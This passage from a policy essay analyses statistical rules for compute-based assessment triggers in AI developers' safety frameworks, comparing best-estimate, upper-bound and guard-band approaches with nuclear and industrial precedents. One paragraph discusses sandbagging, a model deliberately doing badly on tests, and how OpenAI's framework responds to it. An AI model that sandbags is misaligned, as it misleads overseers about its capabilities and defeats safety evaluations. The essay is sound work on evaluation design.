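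Anthropic's defenders have several replies. A 26-point jump does not by itself imply a fourfold increase, because that depends on how many points a fourfold increase normally adds on this test, which Anthropic did not report. Anthropic also described the gains in risk-related areas as consistent with incremental training and elicitation techniques, and it had a separate, time-based rule for such gains. Finally, *Opus 4.1 is an incremental improvement*, a commentary on a later release, argues that every trigger has to exempt some improvements because nobody wants a full round of tests for every minor revision.

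The test results suggest that the decision did no harm, but they don't show that the trigger was right, since a badly chosen trigger would also let harmless models through. The critics have a stronger case about the missing number, because Anthropic's statement is compatible with an estimate of either 2 or 3.9. At an s of 0.35, an estimate of 2 would have left about a 2% chance that the true multiple was 4 or more, and an estimate of 3.9 would have left a 47% chance.

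### Later models

Anthropic handled later releases similarly. In October 2024, its *Model Card Addendum* reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the new Claude 3.5 Haiku had not triggered the full protocol. They scored 78% and 74% on the same coding test. The addendum gives a 95% interval of 11.3% to 18.5% for the upgraded Sonnet's 14.9% score on a computer-use benchmark, but it gives no effective-compute multiple and doesn't identify the reference model. If the reference model was still Claude 3 Opus, the coding score had risen from 38% to 78% without a required assessment. If the voluntary tests in June counted as a full assessment, the comparison started from 64%.

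In August 2025, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) stated that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither the 4x nor the six-month criterion relative to Claude Opus 4. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that that model was also below the "notably more capable" standard. Neither explanation includes a multiple, nor does the account of the release decision in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, models that did go through a full assessment.

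Anthropic voluntarily tested all the exempt models, so these cases don't show what happens when a developer relies on the best estimate alone to decide whether to test. The voluntary tests were not always a full substitute for a required assessment. For Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic relied on automated tests, whereas its assessment of the Claude 4 models also included trials with human participants and attempts by outside experts to elicit dangerous help. Anthropic applied its stricter Level 3 protections to Sonnet 4.5 as a precaution, because the model outperformed Opus 4.1 on many tests and Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed them. A missed trigger does less damage when the developer already applies the safeguards an assessment might have required.

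Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has made similar comparisons in words. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. These are still best estimates, but they use "more capable" instead of a multiple of 4, and the summary statements include no confidence level.

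## Reporting an interval and acting on its upper bound

Under the upper-bound rule, a developer must assess a new model in full unless the upper bound of the multiple is below the trigger. This reverses the burden of proof, because the developer can skip the assessment only with strong evidence that the model is below the trigger. None of the three published triggers works this way. The idea comes from other fields, chiefly nuclear reactor licensing, and the calculations below adapt it to effective compute.

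### The rule and its error rates

The upper bound depends on the best estimate, k, and the log standard error, s:

upper bound = k × e^(z × s)

The value of z sets the confidence level. For a one-sided 95% bound it is 1.645. One side is enough, because an estimate that is too high cannot cause a missed trigger. In the running example, k is 2.8 and s is 0.35, which gives

2.8 × e^(1.645 × 0.35) ≈ 5.0

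That is above 4, so the developer must assess a model that the best-estimate rule would have let through.

Dividing the trigger by the same factor leads to the same decisions. With an s of 0.35, the lowered trigger is 4 × e^(−1.645 × 0.35), or about 2.25, so the developer assesses every model with a best estimate of 2.25 or more. If the developer had no prior reason to favour one multiple over another, an estimate of 2.25 leaves a 5% chance that the true multiple is 4 or more. Under the best-estimate rule, the developer would leave models unassessed when that chance was as high as 50%.

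The table shows how often the upper-bound rule errs if the errors in ln k are again normal and average out to zero.

| True multiple | Type of error | s = 0.15 | s = 0.35 | s = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needless trigger | under 1% | 1% | 19% |
| 1.5 | Needless trigger | under 1% | 12% | 44% |
| 2 | Needless trigger | under 1% | 37% | 65% |
| 3 | Needless trigger | 39% | 79% | 87% |
| 4 | Missed trigger | 5% | 5% | 5% |
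| 5 | Missed trigger | under 1% | 1% | 2% |

A model exactly at the trigger goes unassessed 5% of the time regardless of measurement quality, but poor measurement leads to needless triggers. Suppose again that s is 0.35 and that true multiples are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 8. Switching from the best-estimate rule to the upper-bound rule reduces missed triggers from about 10% of all models to about 0.5%, but raises needless triggers from about 10% to 36%. The developer would assess about 85% of its models instead of half.

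The upper-bound rule also gives some protection against bias. If the floor bias described earlier makes a true multiple of 4.7 look like 4.0, the best-estimate rule misses half of such models, while the upper-bound rule misses 5%.

### Building the interval

These error rates hold only if s is right. A developer that reported an s of 0.15 when the real figure was 0.35 would in effect use a trigger of 3.1, and would miss 24% rather than 5% of models with a true multiple of 4.

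The most flexible way to build the interval is the bootstrap, which Besiroglu and colleagues used on the Chinchilla law. In each repetition, the developer refits the curve, adds random noise to both models' results, reads both models off that same curve, and calculates the multiple k. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of these multiples.

The errors that a bootstrap leaves out can change the decision. Suppose the bootstrap gives the developer in the running example an s of 0.20. The upper bound is then 3.9, so the developer skips the assessment. If the choice of tests and baseline adds an error of 0.25 and the form of the curve adds 0.10, the combined s is about 0.34. The upper bound rises to 4.9, so the developer has to assess the model. The developer can add these errors after the bootstrap, as here, or vary the test weights, baseline and type of curve at random within it. Either way,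 someone has to judge how much these choices could plausibly vary.

The formula k × e^(z × s) is also an approximation. The logarithm of the multiple is ln(r_old / r_new) divided by the exponent α, and dividing by an uncertain number skews the result. If α is 0.03 lower than the estimate, the logarithm rises by more than it would fall if α were 0.03 higher.

Edgar Fieller devised a method for such ratios. The developer takes a candidate value m for ln k and calculates the gap minus m × α. If m is the true value, this difference should be zero apart from measurement error. The developer keeps every candidate for which the difference is within 1.645 times its standard error of zero, and the largest of them is the logarithm of the upper bound. Suppose that α is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.03, and the gap is 0.1545 with an independent standard error of 0.042. The best estimate is 2.8 and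 s is about 0.35, as in the running example, but Fieller's method gives an upper bound of 5.9 instead of 5.0. If the standard error of α exceeds about 61% of α, there is no finite upper bound, and the developer must assess the model.

The upper bound can also be infinite when the new model's loss is near the floor of the curve. The developer fits the curve to baseline data to predict loss from compute, then uses it in reverse to infer compute from loss. To find the upper bound, the developer draws a band around the curve to allow for error and a horizontal line at the new model's loss, then takes the largest compute at which the line is still inside the band. Where the curve is nearly flat, even a narrow band covers a wide range of compute. If the new model's loss is 0.04 above the estimated floor and the floor has a standard error of 0.03, a one-sided 95% allowance raises the floor by 0.05,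 which puts it above the model's loss. The line then never leaves the band, so the upper bound is infinite.

The width of the band depends on whether it describes the curve or a single new model. A confidence interval for the curve shows how precisely the baseline runs determine the recipe's average result, and it narrows as the developer adds runs. A prediction interval shows where one new result could fall, and it is wider because it also includes the scatter of individual results around the average. Adding baseline runs does not reduce that scatter. If the curve has a standard error of 0.001 nats near the new model and single results scatter by 0.002, the combined error is √(0.001² + 0.002²), or about 0.0022.

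A developer forecasting the multiple of a model it has not yet trained needs the full prediction interval. Once the model exists, the variation between training runs is arguably no longer error, since a lucky run really does produce a better model, but the noise from a finite test remains.

### Reporting the interval without acting on it

A developer can publish an interval and still act on the best estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among leading AI developers, notes that results may include error margins or confidence intervals, because small differences in performance could affect judgements about capability.

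Publishing the interval shows outsiders how close a decision was. Under the best-estimate rule, an estimate of 2.8 leads to the same decision whether its upper bound is 3.1 or 7, but a board or regulator might want to question the decision only in the second case. Readers can also apply a stricter or looser standard than the company's.

Publishing an interval also lets the developer check it later. Once the developer has larger baseline runs, it can remeasure its old models and count how often the revised multiple exceeds the old upper bound, which should happen for about one model in 20. The developer will have few models, so the check is weak, but it could still reveal a large failure. If the intervals were sound and their errors independent, the chance of three or more such cases in ten models would be only about 1%.

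In the running example, the developer would still skip the assessment unless someone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer read the interval and ordered it.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators have long required operators to act on an upper bound. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its coolant, the fuel rods heat up, and the emergency cooling system must keep their metal cladding at or below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Operators can't break the main pipe of a working reactor to test this, so they rely on simulations. The current US rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), requires operators who use realistic simulations to estimate the uncertainty in the results and allow for it, so that there is "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits.

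The original 1974 rules had no such requirement, and operators used deliberately pessimistic assumptions instead. According to a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), later research showed that real temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. The pessimistic method had restricted how some plants could operate and had diverted experts from real safety questions to calculations known to be physically unrealistic. From 1988 the NRC let operators use realistic calculations with an explicit allowance for uncertainty, and kept the old method as an alternative.

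The guide accepted a probability of 95%, mainly for consistency with engineering practice. It also let operators use two standard deviations instead of 1.645, to allow for uncertainty about the shape of the distribution. For the developer in the running example, using two standard deviations would lower the effective trigger from 2.25 to about 2.0.

Regulators later made the standard more exact with the 95/95 criterion. The first 95 is the probability that the temperature stays below the limit, given the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs. The second is the statistical confidence in that probability, given that the operator ran only a limited number of simulations. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, describes the usual way to meet the criterion, which the statistician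 Samuel Wilks devised in 1941. The operator runs 59 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and compares the highest temperature with the limit. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so the highest result is above that percentile with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Mendizábal Sanz stresses that the default hypothesis should be that the plant does not meet the criterion, so the operator has to prove that it does. Similarly, the default under the upper-bound rule is that a new AI model has reached the trigger.

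The second 95 matters less to an AI developer. Refitting a curve takes little compute, so the developer can run thousands of bootstrap repetitions instead of 59, which almost eliminates the uncertainty from a limited number of repetitions. The developer's main uncertainty is about the tests and the baseline, and running more repetitions will not reveal it.

The NRC guide is more useful on extrapolation. Most experiments on coolant loss took place in facilities much smaller than a power reactor, just as most baseline runs are much smaller than a frontier training run. The guide told operators to compare their simulations with experiments of several sizes and to include the effect of any extrapolation in the uncertainty. It ruled out software that scaled poorly and erred in the unsafe direction.

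US operators must also report errors they find in their calculations. Under the eCFR text, if temperature changes and corrections add up to more than 50°F, with decreases counted as positive, the operator has 30 days to report them and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. An AI developer could similarly recheck any decision to skip an assessment if a corrected baseline curve moved an old multiple by more than a set percentage.

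The analogy is weaker for consequences. Exceeding the temperature limit could severely damage a reactor, whereas a model that reaches the trigger is only due for a test and may be harmless. The familiar use of 95% in nuclear engineering is therefore a poor reason to choose it for AI, where the right level depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

### Related practice and research in AI

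Some AI developers reason informally in a similar way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may accept a modest gain on benchmarks without further tests if the model is so far from a dangerous threshold that it would not be close even if the measurement were badly off. They may also choose to assess too many models rather than too few, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than extra testing. The forum gives no confidence level for either judgement.

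OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions an upper bound in a passage on sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use, for example by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI might respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or by using "a conservative upper bound of the model's non-sandbagged evaluation results". This clause covers dangerous-capability scores, not effective compute, and doesn't specify a confidence level or method. Sandbagging is also a harder problem than noise, because if a model is underperforming, repeating the test only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The developer has to estimate separately how far the results understate the model's ability.

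In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI gave this warning because it could not show that the capabilities were absent, which is the same burden of proof applied to a danger level instead of a testing trigger.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, provides a one-sided statistical test for that kind of claim. A policy sets a success rate on some dangerous task, such as 1%, and evaluators run independent trials. They can conclude that the model's true rate is lower only if a model with a 1% success rate would rarely succeed as few times as the tested model did.

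An evaluation that records no successes may still have too few trials to support an all-clear. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if the true success rate is 1%, evaluators need 299 trials without a success to keep the risk of a false all-clear below 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative results rested on too little testing to support the accompanying policy claims.

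Bounding the rate of very rare harms becomes impractical. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output at a given rate with one that does so at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests with no harmful output shift the odds between the two by less than a factor of two. Bounding a multiple of effective compute is much easier, because almost every test answer gives some information about a model's general ability. But general ability is only a proxy for the danger.

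Two of the methods in the ICML paper would also help with a multiple. One is sequential testing, in which evaluators check the evidence as it comes in and stop when it is clear enough. This needs up to 40% fewer trials on average if the capability is absent. A developer close to the trigger will be tempted to keep adding test questions and recalculating until the upper bound falls below 4. Doing this with an ordinary 95% bound raises the risk of a missed trigger above 5%, but a proper sequential test accounts for the repeated checks.

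The other is a correction for testing several capabilities at once. Suppose a developer calculates a separate multiple for each of five risk areas and decides separately whether to assess each one. If all five have just reached 4x and their errors are independent, the chance of wrongly skipping at least one is 23%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by five. At an s of 0.35, that lowers the effective trigger from 2.25 to 1.77. The developer doesn't need the correction if it assesses every area whenever any one upper bound reaches 4.

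All of these bounds concern measurement error, but a model may be able to do more than any test has shown. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves a model has at least that much ability, but real-world use may bring out much more. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts this but objects that the tests' purpose is to put an upper bound on capabilities.

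A ratio avoids part of this problem. If the developer underestimates the new model and the reference model equally, the errors may largely cancel. But if the new model gains more from good prompting or tools than the reference model does, the errors won't cancel and the upper bound will be too low, however carefully the developer calculated it.

### The value of better measurement

The best argument for the upper-bound rule is that it rewards developers for measuring well. In the running example, the developer could avoid the assessment by reducing s from 0.35 to below about 0.22, if the best estimate stayed at 2.8. Under the best-estimate rule, the developer would already be exempt and have no such reason to improve its measurements.

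The rule also lets a developer work out in advance how precise its measurements need to be. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (2026) recommends this approach in industrial quality control, with sample sizes chosen for the reliability of the decision as well as the precision of the estimate. To have an 80% chance of skipping the assessment of a model with a true multiple of 2, a developer would need an s of at most 0.28. For a true multiple of 3, it would need an s of at most 0.12, which is below the range that scaling research supports. Some needless assessments of models with true multiples just below 4 are therefore unavoidable under this rule.

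Extra testing may also achieve less than a developer hopes. Suppose the choice of tests and baseline accounts for 0.25 of the 0.35 in s. Even if the developer eliminated every other source of error, s would be 0.25 and the effective trigger 2.65, so a model with an estimate of 2.8 would still need an assessment. To reduce s further, the developer would have to find out which tests and baselines best track danger, which is much harder than adding test questions.

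Honest disagreements about s matter more under this rule. Suppose two developers both have an estimate of 2.8. One reports an s of 0.06 and gets an upper bound of 3.1. The other counts every source of error, reports an s of 0.56, and gets an upper bound of 7.0, so only the more thorough developer has to assess its model. To prevent this, and to make error bars harder to manipulate, a policy would have to list the sources of error that s must include.

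If measurement is so poor that s reaches about 0.84, the effective trigger falls to 1, and the developer must assess every model whose best estimate matches or exceeds the reference model. A careful comparison would probably have a lower s, but a small benchmark could reach this level. On the hypothetical benchmark described earlier, where a fourfold increase in compute adds 10 points, cutting the number of questions to 100 would produce an s of about 0.90 from sampling error alone.

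A defender of the rule could reply that a developer should test if it cannot tell a fourfold advance from no advance. That is reasonable for a single model, but as a standing policy it means spending resources on a measurement that rarely changes the decision.

The number of assessments rises well before that point. If a developer tracks its models continuously and assesses them each time the estimate reaches the effective trigger, the 64-fold rise that requires three rounds of testing at 4x requires about five when s is 0.35 and nearly nine when s is 0.55. Uncertainty affects lower triggers even more. With OpenAI's original 2x trigger, the effective trigger is 1.12 when s is 0.35 and falls to 1 when s is 0.42.

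## Building a fixed margin into the trigger

A developer can avoid arguments about s by lowering the trigger beforehand. If a 4x increase in effective compute ought to prompt an assessment, the developer might set the working trigger at 3x and compare its best estimate with that. The margin is the same for every model, however precise the measurement. In the running example, the best estimate of 2.8x is below 3x, so the developer skips the assessment.

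OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not describe their triggers as including a margin for measurement error. The closest precedent is the guard band that inspectors use when measuring industrial parts. The error rates given here are based on that idea, applied to effective compute.

A fixed margin, like the best-estimate rule, is easy for outsiders to check and leaves no error bars to argue over. People can still disagree about the size of the margin, but they can settle it once, when the company writes the policy and before anyone knows which models it will affect. Under the upper-bound rule, people may argue about s again for every model near the trigger, often while a release is waiting.

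The margin works better as a factor than as a subtraction because errors in a multiple are proportional to its size. Subtracting 1 from OpenAI's 2x trigger would lower it to 1x, which would catch every model that matched the reference model. Multiplying by 0.75 turns triggers of 2x, 4x and 6x into 1.5x, 3x and 4.5x, and gives the same protection at each trigger for a given s.

A trigger of 4 with a margin of 1 works the same from day to day as a trigger of 3, but the two differ when the company revises its policy. If the policy records the target of 4 separately, a later move from 3 to 3.5 implies that the company trusts its measurements more, and outsiders can ask for the evidence. If the policy contains only the number 3, nobody can tell from the same change whether the company has improved its measurements or accepted more risk.

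### Error rates

If the errors in ln k are normal with mean zero, the chance of missing a model at exactly 4x is Φ(ln(3/4) / s). That is 0.2% when s is 0.1, 21% when s is 0.35 and 34% when s is 0.7. Under the best-estimate rule it is 50% in all three cases, so the margin always helps, but how much it helps depends on s, which a fixed margin does not adjust for. The table covers the range of s that scaling research supports.

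| True multiple | Type of error | s = 0.15 | s = 0.35 | s = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Needless trigger | under 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | Needless trigger | under 1% | 12% | 23% |
| 3 | Needless trigger | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | Missed trigger | 3% | 21% | 30% |
| 5 | Missed trigger | under 1% | 7% | 18% |
| 6 | Missed trigger | under 1% | 2% | 10% |

Suppose again that true multiples are spread evenly between 2 and 8 on a logarithmic scale. At an s of 0.35, a trigger of 3 produces missed triggers for about 3% of all models and needless triggers for 22%. The best-estimate rule produces each kind of error for about 10% of models, and the upper-bound rule produces missed triggers for 0.5% and needless triggers for 36%.

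With a fixed margin, as measurement gets worse and s rises from 0.15 to 0.55, needless triggers barely change, from 21% to 23% of models, but missed triggers rise from about 0.1% to 7%. The burden of poor measurement therefore falls mostly on the public, because more models that need assessment go without it, whereas under the upper-bound rule it falls on the developer, who has to run extra assessments.

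To miss a model at 4x only 5% of the time, the company would need a trigger of 3.1 if s were 0.15, 2.25 if s were 0.35, and 1.6 if s were 0.55. A trigger of 3 is low enough only if s is at most about 0.17. A cautious company could choose 2.25 for everyone, but that would penalise developers that measure well. A developer with an s of 0.15 would have a 76% chance of having to assess a model with a true multiple of 2.5, compared with 7% under the upper-bound rule.

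The lowered trigger also adds testing even when every measurement is perfect. Over a 64-fold rise in effective compute, a trigger of 3 requires nearly four rounds instead of the three needed with a trigger of 4.

A margin also gives some protection against bias. If a misplaced floor made a true multiple of 4.7 look like 4.0, as in the earlier example, the developer would miss 21% of such models at an s of 0.35, instead of half. But the rule fails if the bias is larger than the margin. If a true multiple of 4 looked like 2.9 on average, the developer would miss most such models, and more precise measurement would increase the share it missed.

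### Guard bands in industrial measurement

Factories face a similar problem when a part measures just inside its permitted size. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide prepared jointly by international measurement and standards bodies, distinguishes the limit on the part's true size from the limit on its measured size. The gap between the two limits is the guard band.

Without a guard band, the inspector accepts any part whose measured size is within the permitted range. The guide calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because the producer and the user share the consequences of wrong decisions. It is the industrial version of the best-estimate rule, and the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% near the limit. A guard band moves the measured limit inward, which makes the inspector less likely to accept a bad part (the consumer's risk) but more likely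 to reject a good one (the producer's risk). In AI, the consumer's risk corresponds to a missed trigger and the producer's risk to a needless one.

Whether the guard band goes inside or outside the limit depends on what a party is trying to prove. The international rule for machined parts is ISO 14253-1, *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), which ISO confirmed in 2023. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023). Under this rule, uncertainty "always counts against the party who is verifying conformity or nonconformity". A supplier trying to prove that a part is good must show that it is inside the limit by at least the guard band, while a customer trying to prove that the part is bad must show that it is outside by at least the guard band.

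Neither side can prove its case in the zone between those two positions. A reseller can get stuck with a part in that zone because it can't prove to its supplier that the part is bad or to its own customer that the part is good.

An AI developer that skips an assessment is claiming that its model is below the trigger. Under the industrial principle, uncertainty should count against the developer, which means lowering the working trigger. If a regulator wanted to prove that the developer had skipped a required assessment, uncertainty would count against the regulator. With an s of 0.35 and a trigger of 4, the developer could prove its case only with an estimate below about 2.2, and the regulator only with one above about 7.1. If a policy doesn't assign the burden of proof, estimates between those two values are open to dispute.

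The current ISO rule usually sets the guard band at 1.65 times the standard uncertainty, which gives 95% confidence. The parties can agree in writing on another level. Earlier editions used a factor of 2, which leaves at most a 2.3% chance of accepting a bad part when there is a single limit. ISO dropped that default because it could raise production costs unnecessarily.

The factor has to be larger when the uncertainty is estimated from only a few observations. The OIML guide gives the example of a laboratory testing for nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals, against a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory estimates a standard deviation of 0.20 from only ten test samples, so it uses a factor of 1.83. It treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or above, because it has to show that the animal exceeded the threshold. By the same method, a developer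 that estimated its whole s from three baseline recipes would need a factor of 2.92. At an s of 0.35, that would lower a trigger of 4 to about 1.4.

The ISO guard band widens as measurement gets worse, so it is the upper-bound rule expressed as a lowered trigger. A fixed margin matches it only when s is known and constant. This is often true in industry, where uncertainty may depend on the instrument's design and very little on the item measured. In another OIML example, a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police need a reading of about 107 km/h. They can apply that figure to every car without calculating a new interval.

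There is no standard procedure for measuring effective compute. Each developer chooses its own tests, baseline recipe and curve, and these choices produce much of the error. A fixed margin would be much easier to defend if developers agreed on a common procedure and someone established its s.

An AI policy could also limit the uncertainty directly. According to OIML, regulators of measuring instruments have sometimes used simple acceptance only when the expanded uncertainty, which is twice the standard uncertainty, is no more than a third of the permitted error. An AI policy could similarly combine a trigger of 3 with a maximum s of 0.17 and require an assessment from any developer that could not measure that precisely. The chance of missing a model at 4x would then be at most 5%. But the company and its critics would again be arguing about error bars, and 0.17 is close to the best a developer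 could expect to achieve. A maximum of 0.35 would be more realistic, but would raise the highest possible chance of missing such a model to 21%.

The benefit of a guard band also depends on how many items fall near the limit. If a company's models usually advance by less than 1.3x or more than 10x, triggers of 3x and 4x nearly always lead to the same decision.

### The European allowance for training compute

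European regulators have set an acceptable margin of error for estimates of training compute, which is a different quantity from effective compute. The EU's AI Act uses a training-compute threshold to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate training compute and let them use others. Under the guidelines, the Commission accepts an estimate if the developer's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30% of the reported value. It allows this margin because exact figures are difficult to produce, for example before training has finished. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

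This allowance limits how inaccurate the estimate may be, much like the maximum uncertainty for measuring instruments, but it does not lower the threshold itself. A developer that reported 80% of the threshold could have a true figure 4% above the threshold and still be within the permitted error. To rule that out, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by 1.3.

The European 30% figure applies to a count of operations, which is much easier to estimate than effective compute. It is therefore weak support for lowering a 4x trigger to 3, even though 4 divided by 1.3 is about 3.1. In the first of the Commission's two methods, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, a model used 200,000 hours of chip time at an assumed 50% of peak speed, for a total of about 10^23 FLOP. If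 the true share were 40%, the total would be 20% lower. With effective compute, by contrast, a 1% error in the remaining loss can change the multiple by 7% or more.

The other method, which applies to a common type of large language model, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from) and by 6. Neither method relies on a baseline curve or a choice of tests, which cause some of the largest errors in effective-compute estimates.

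The Commission's count also leaves out most of what effective compute is supposed to add. Developers need not include compute spent on exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, or on training a larger "parent" model whose outputs help train a smaller one (distillation). Both can make a model much better without adding much to its own total. A developer could therefore know its training compute to within 30% but have a much less certain estimate of the multiple.

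### The margin and the safety buffer

The safety buffer allows for a model's advance, and a margin allows for error in measuring that advance. The buffer divided by the trigger gives the slack, which is the factor left over if a model only just fails the warning tests and the company retests exactly on schedule.

Anthropic's 2023 figures of 6x and 4x left a slack of 1.5x to cover both training during the tests and measurement error. If testing takes a month and the model's effective compute keeps growing at 11.8x a year, the pace implied by Anthropic's estimates for the industry, it grows by a factor of about 1.23 during the tests. That leaves a factor of only 1.22 for measurement error.

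Google's two figures were both 6x, which gave a slack of 1. Its time limits were also equal. It aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress, using tests that a model would pass while it was still at least three months of fine-tuning away from a critical level.

The table shows how a margin would have changed the slack. The last column assumes that the reference model only just failed the warning tests, that s is 0.35, and that the developer measures the new model once, as it reaches the danger point.

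| Rule | Buffer | Trigger | Slack | Chance of missing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 12% |
| The same with a margin | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2% |
| Google, 2024 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| The same with a margin | 6 | 4.5 | 1.33 | 21% |

If the developer also had to finish a month of tests before the model became dangerous, the margin would reduce Anthropic's figure from 28% to 8%.

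These figures all assume that the buffer is as large as stated, but in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not predict buffers with confidence. It warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary. The same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities. Still, a model that underperforms on the warning tests will pass them later than it should, which makes the real buffer smaller.

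The 2023 policy also relied on such predictions in the other direction. If a model passed the warning tests without adequate safeguards in place, Anthropic would pause training and investigate whether the tests were too cautious, meaning that they created a buffer greater than 6x. If they were, and the model was not close to the next danger level, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. A company needs a confident estimate of the buffer to apply this rule confidently.

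A margin on the multiple only partly makes up for an uncertain buffer. Suppose the company's best guess for the buffer is 6x, with a log standard error of 0.4. With an s of 0.35, the combined log standard error is about 0.53. The chance of missing a model that has reached the danger point is then 22% with a trigger of 4 and 10% with a trigger of 3. If the real buffer is 3x, even the lowered trigger leaves no slack.

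### A smaller interval near a danger threshold

A fixed margin also stays the same however close the reference model was to being dangerous. The footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy addressed this by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer set a limit below 4x when a model was just short of a danger threshold.

Unlike a fixed margin, the footnote gave no replacement figure and left the decision to the officer. It also restricted training, whereas a lowered trigger only brings the next assessment forward. Its stated purpose was to limit risk from a model near the threshold, not to correct for measurement error. In practice, a shorter interval would partly serve both purposes. If the officer set a limit of 2x and s were 0.35, a model that had really advanced 4x would have about a 2% chance of appearing under the limit.

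In 2023, Anthropic also suggested that more dangerous models might need a more conservative buffer to account for the pace of improvements after pretraining.

A company could set the trigger by dividing the reference model's estimated distance from danger by the slack it wants to keep. With a desired slack of 2, a reference model 8x below the danger point would get a trigger of 4x, and one 3x below would get a trigger of 1.5x. The extra testing would then happen where a missed trigger could do the most harm. But the company would need a numerical estimate of the distance to danger, the kind of prediction Anthropic could not make with confidence in 2024. Without one, someone would have to judge how close the model is, and outsiders could no longer check the decision against a single number fixed in advance.

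## Full reassessment when a model cannot be placed on the curve

An upper bound or a margin allows for error in the multiple, but only if a true multiple exists. Sometimes none does, because no amount of compute would make the baseline recipe produce a model like the new one. Under the fourth rule, the developer must first show that the new model belongs on the baseline curve. If the developer can't show this, it must assess the model in full, whatever number the fit produces.

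None of the three published triggers contained this rule. The nearest precedents are a clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy and a provision in a European code of practice, and neither mentions a curve.

### How placement fails

The simplest problem is that a model can be too far beyond the baseline runs. At 300 times their range, curves that fit the same data about equally well can disagree by a factor of 14 or more about the compute behind a given loss, so the data don't determine the model's effective-compute multiple, even if one exists.

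A change of tokeniser causes a different problem. The tokeniser is the software that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, and developers often report loss per piece. Longer pieces raise that figure without making the model worse. The two models from the corrected Chinchilla law have losses of 1.974 and 1.940, which give a multiple of 3.9. If the new model's pieces were just 1% longer on average, its reported loss would rise to about 1.959 and the multiple would fall to 1.7. To correct for this, the developer must remember to divide the total loss by the amount of text instead of the number of pieces. OpenAI switched tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the company's published loss figures may not correct for the switch.

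Training data can also distort the comparison. If a developer trains its new model on more code, the model's loss on code will fall more than its gain in general ability would explain. Loss levels cannot be compared between companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

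A distilled model may answer test questions much better than its loss on ordinary text would suggest, so its test scores place it higher on the curve than its loss does. The size of the gap depends on the larger model it learned from, which the baseline curve doesn't account for.

The best-documented cause is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems after pretraining. In 2025, Anthropic defined effective compute as "a performance improvement from a pretrained model", which did not clearly cover gains from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's pretraining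 losses in November and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

Kaplan compared these losses with scores on Anthropic's own capability index. The first three columns come from the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article.

| Comparison | Change in loss | Gain on the index | Multiple implied by the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | −0.028 | 10 points | about 12 |
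| GPT-4o to o1 | about 0 | 15.5 points | about 50 |
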